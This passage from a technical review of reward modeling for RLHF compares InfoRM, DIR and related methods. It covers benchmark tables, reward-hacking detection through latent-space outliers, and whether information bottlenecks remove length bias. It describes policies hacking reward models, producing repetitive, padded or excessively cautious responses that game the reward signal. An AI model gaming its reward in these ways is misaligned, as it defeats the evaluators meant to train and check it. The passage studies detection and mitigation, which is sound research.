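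They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on human preferences, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies. InfoRM won 49% of comparisons and lost 20% on helpfulness prompts against a plain reward model with a tuned KL penalty on the policy. It won 39% and lost 26% against the same baseline on AlpacaFarm, whose prompts come from other sources. InfoRM nearly tied on AlpacaFarm with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models (30% to 29%).

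*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports accuracy for four base models. Each cell gives the plain reward model's result, then InfoRM's. Of the four test sets, only Anthropic Helpful is in-distribution.

| Base model | Anthropic Helpful | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.6 / 73.7 | 64.9 / 68.7 | 62.1 / 63.3 | 40.6 / 46.9 |
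| Llama3-8B | 73.4 / 73.6 | 68.9 / 71.2 | 61.1 / 61.5 | 44.0 / 45.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7 / 73.6 | 70.0 / 72.1 | 61.8 / 62.2 | 47.9 / 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 / 74.4 | 77.3 / 78.5 | 65.6 / 66.2 | 53.9 / 54.5 |

InfoRM doesn't improve scores on familiar pairs. It adds 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench, with the smallest gain for the strongest base model, and about a point or less on RM-Bench. Only overall scores are available for RM-Bench, and these can hide a shift from easy pairs to hard ones, as they did for the sum-to-zero penalty.

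Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem that bounds a model's generalisation error by the information in its latent representation. The theorem applies only to new data from the training distribution, where InfoRM was no more accurate than the plain model, so it doesn't explain InfoRM's gains on other data.

### Outliers as a sign of reward hacking

Researchers can also use the code to monitor the policy. Miao and colleagues passed responses from before and after reinforcement learning through InfoRM. Responses that GPT-4 had marked as hacked mostly had codes far from those of the original policy's responses, while the codes of normal responses stayed close. In a plain reward model's hidden states, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking.

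The 2024 paper measures this by clustering the new responses' codes and adding up each cluster's distance from the nearest original response, weighted by cluster size. In one run with a plain reward model, the total jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. A developer could stop training at such a jump.

The 2025 paper uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If two independent coordinates have spreads of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Euclidean distance did not separate hacked responses from normal ones. The paper measures severity as the share of responses at distances that fewer than 1% of the original policy's responses should reach.

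The same distance can serve as a penalty on the policy's reward. This helped on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained with InfoRM alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM without a policy penalty won 30% and lost 38% of comparisons against a plain reward model with a KL penalty. With the distance penalty, it won 34% and lost 27%. For Llama3-8B, adding the distance penalty raised wins from 25% to 42% and reduced losses from 27% to 19%.

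However, an outlier is only a response unlike those of the original policy, so a policy that learned a new and better way of answering could also be flagged and penalized. The main evidence that outliers are hacked responses comes from GPT-4's labels, which cover only known patterns such as repetition and excessive caution.

### Whether a bottleneck can remove a predictive shortcut

Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM as filtering out information irrelevant to human preference. But under its objective, a simple feature that predicts the training labels is relevant. Whether the compressed representation keeps that feature depends on how much predictive information it adds beyond the other features.

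In the earlier example with length and relevance, the more relevant response always won, and the longer one won 80% of the time. Relevance alone determines the label, so length adds no further information. A bottleneck with the ideal code would therefore drop length at any positive β, even though length on its own predicts the labels.

Real labels are noisier. Suppose one feature records only which response is longer, the other records only which is more relevant, and their errors in predicting the label are independent. Storing either feature exactly takes 0.69 units of information, which adds a penalty of 0.069 at β = 0.1. The table shows how much information about the label each feature provides on its own.

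| Feature | Information about the label |
|---|---|
| Length, when the longer response wins 58% of the time | 0.013 |
| Relevance, when the more relevant response wins 75% of the time | 0.131 |
| Length, when the longer response wins 80% of the time | 0.193 |

At 58%, which is typical of the helpfulness datasets described earlier, length predicts the labels too weakly to justify the space it takes, so the code drops it. At 80%, the code keeps length, and if it has room for only one feature, it keeps length instead of relevance. Raising β would then make the reward model worse. A bottleneck selects features by how well they predict the labels, so it also drops useful features that matter in only a few pairs.

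This may be why policies trained against InfoRM write substantially shorter responses than those trained against a plain reward model. The shorter responses are only indirect evidence about InfoRM's preference for length, because the policies trained against the plain model also ended up hacking it, and hacking often makes responses longer. Padding correct answers, as Fein and colleagues did, would test that preference directly.

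In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that general compression cannot guarantee that a bias is removed, because nothing in the objective refers to it. Their method, DIR, has the developer specify the bias. A small network learns to predict it from the pair's two hidden states, for example by predicting which response is longer, and the reward model learns to make the hidden states uninformative for that prediction. The paper reports less bias for length, format and sycophancy, as well as better policies.

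If DIR's small network is inaccurate, the bias may seem to be gone when it isn't. Removing the bias completely can also limit the reward model's accuracy. If the longer response really is better in 60% of pairs, a reward model whose choices are independent of length can be right at most 90% of the time. Developers can adjust the weight on the penalty to remove only part of the bias.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue that one can identify the non-spurious factors behind a text even without a proxy for the spurious ones. Their guarantee assumes a model of how both kinds of factor generate the data, because the labels alone are not enough to separate a spurious factor from a non-spurious one that predicts them equally well.

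### When to preserve and when to discard

Developers who anchor the representation assume that pretrained information will help on new data, while those who compress it assume that surplus information carries the spurious features. Suppose arithmetic mistakes are equally common in the chosen and rejected responses of a chat dataset. InfoRM's compressed representation would drop information about arithmetic. An anchored model would keep it in the hidden states, but nothing in the training data would lead its reward head to give it any weight. Neither model would penalise mistakes in new mathematics answers. The preserved information would become useful only if the developer trained a new head on suitable labels.

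Anchoring can help without new labels if it preserves a feature that the head already uses, so that the feature still works on unfamiliar text. In the two-input example from Kumar and colleagues' linear model, the pretrained feature responded equally to both inputs, and fine-tuning on one of them made the responses differ. A pretrained feature for "answers the question" might likewise work on questions about recipes, even if the preference data only covers routers. A bottleneck limits how much information the code carries about the training inputs, but it doesn't constrain how the code responds to other inputs, so it doesn't keep the responses matched.

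The two assumptions are compatible, because a reward model could keep its features close to their pretrained form and still base its score on only a few of them. Preserving the pretrained features should help most when they are good and the preference data are narrow, while discarding some features should be most useful when the spurious ones predict the labels weakly and the useful ones predict them strongly.

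SparseRM comes closest to this combination, since it freezes the network and discards most directions in the representation. Compared with using the whole frozen state, discarding directions lowered accuracy on familiar pairs by at most 0.3 points and raised the scores of policies trained on filtered data by 0.3 to 1.2 points. These differences are too small to be conclusive. Neither InfoRM paper compares its method with GRM or ANCHOR, or adds its compressed code to an anchored network.
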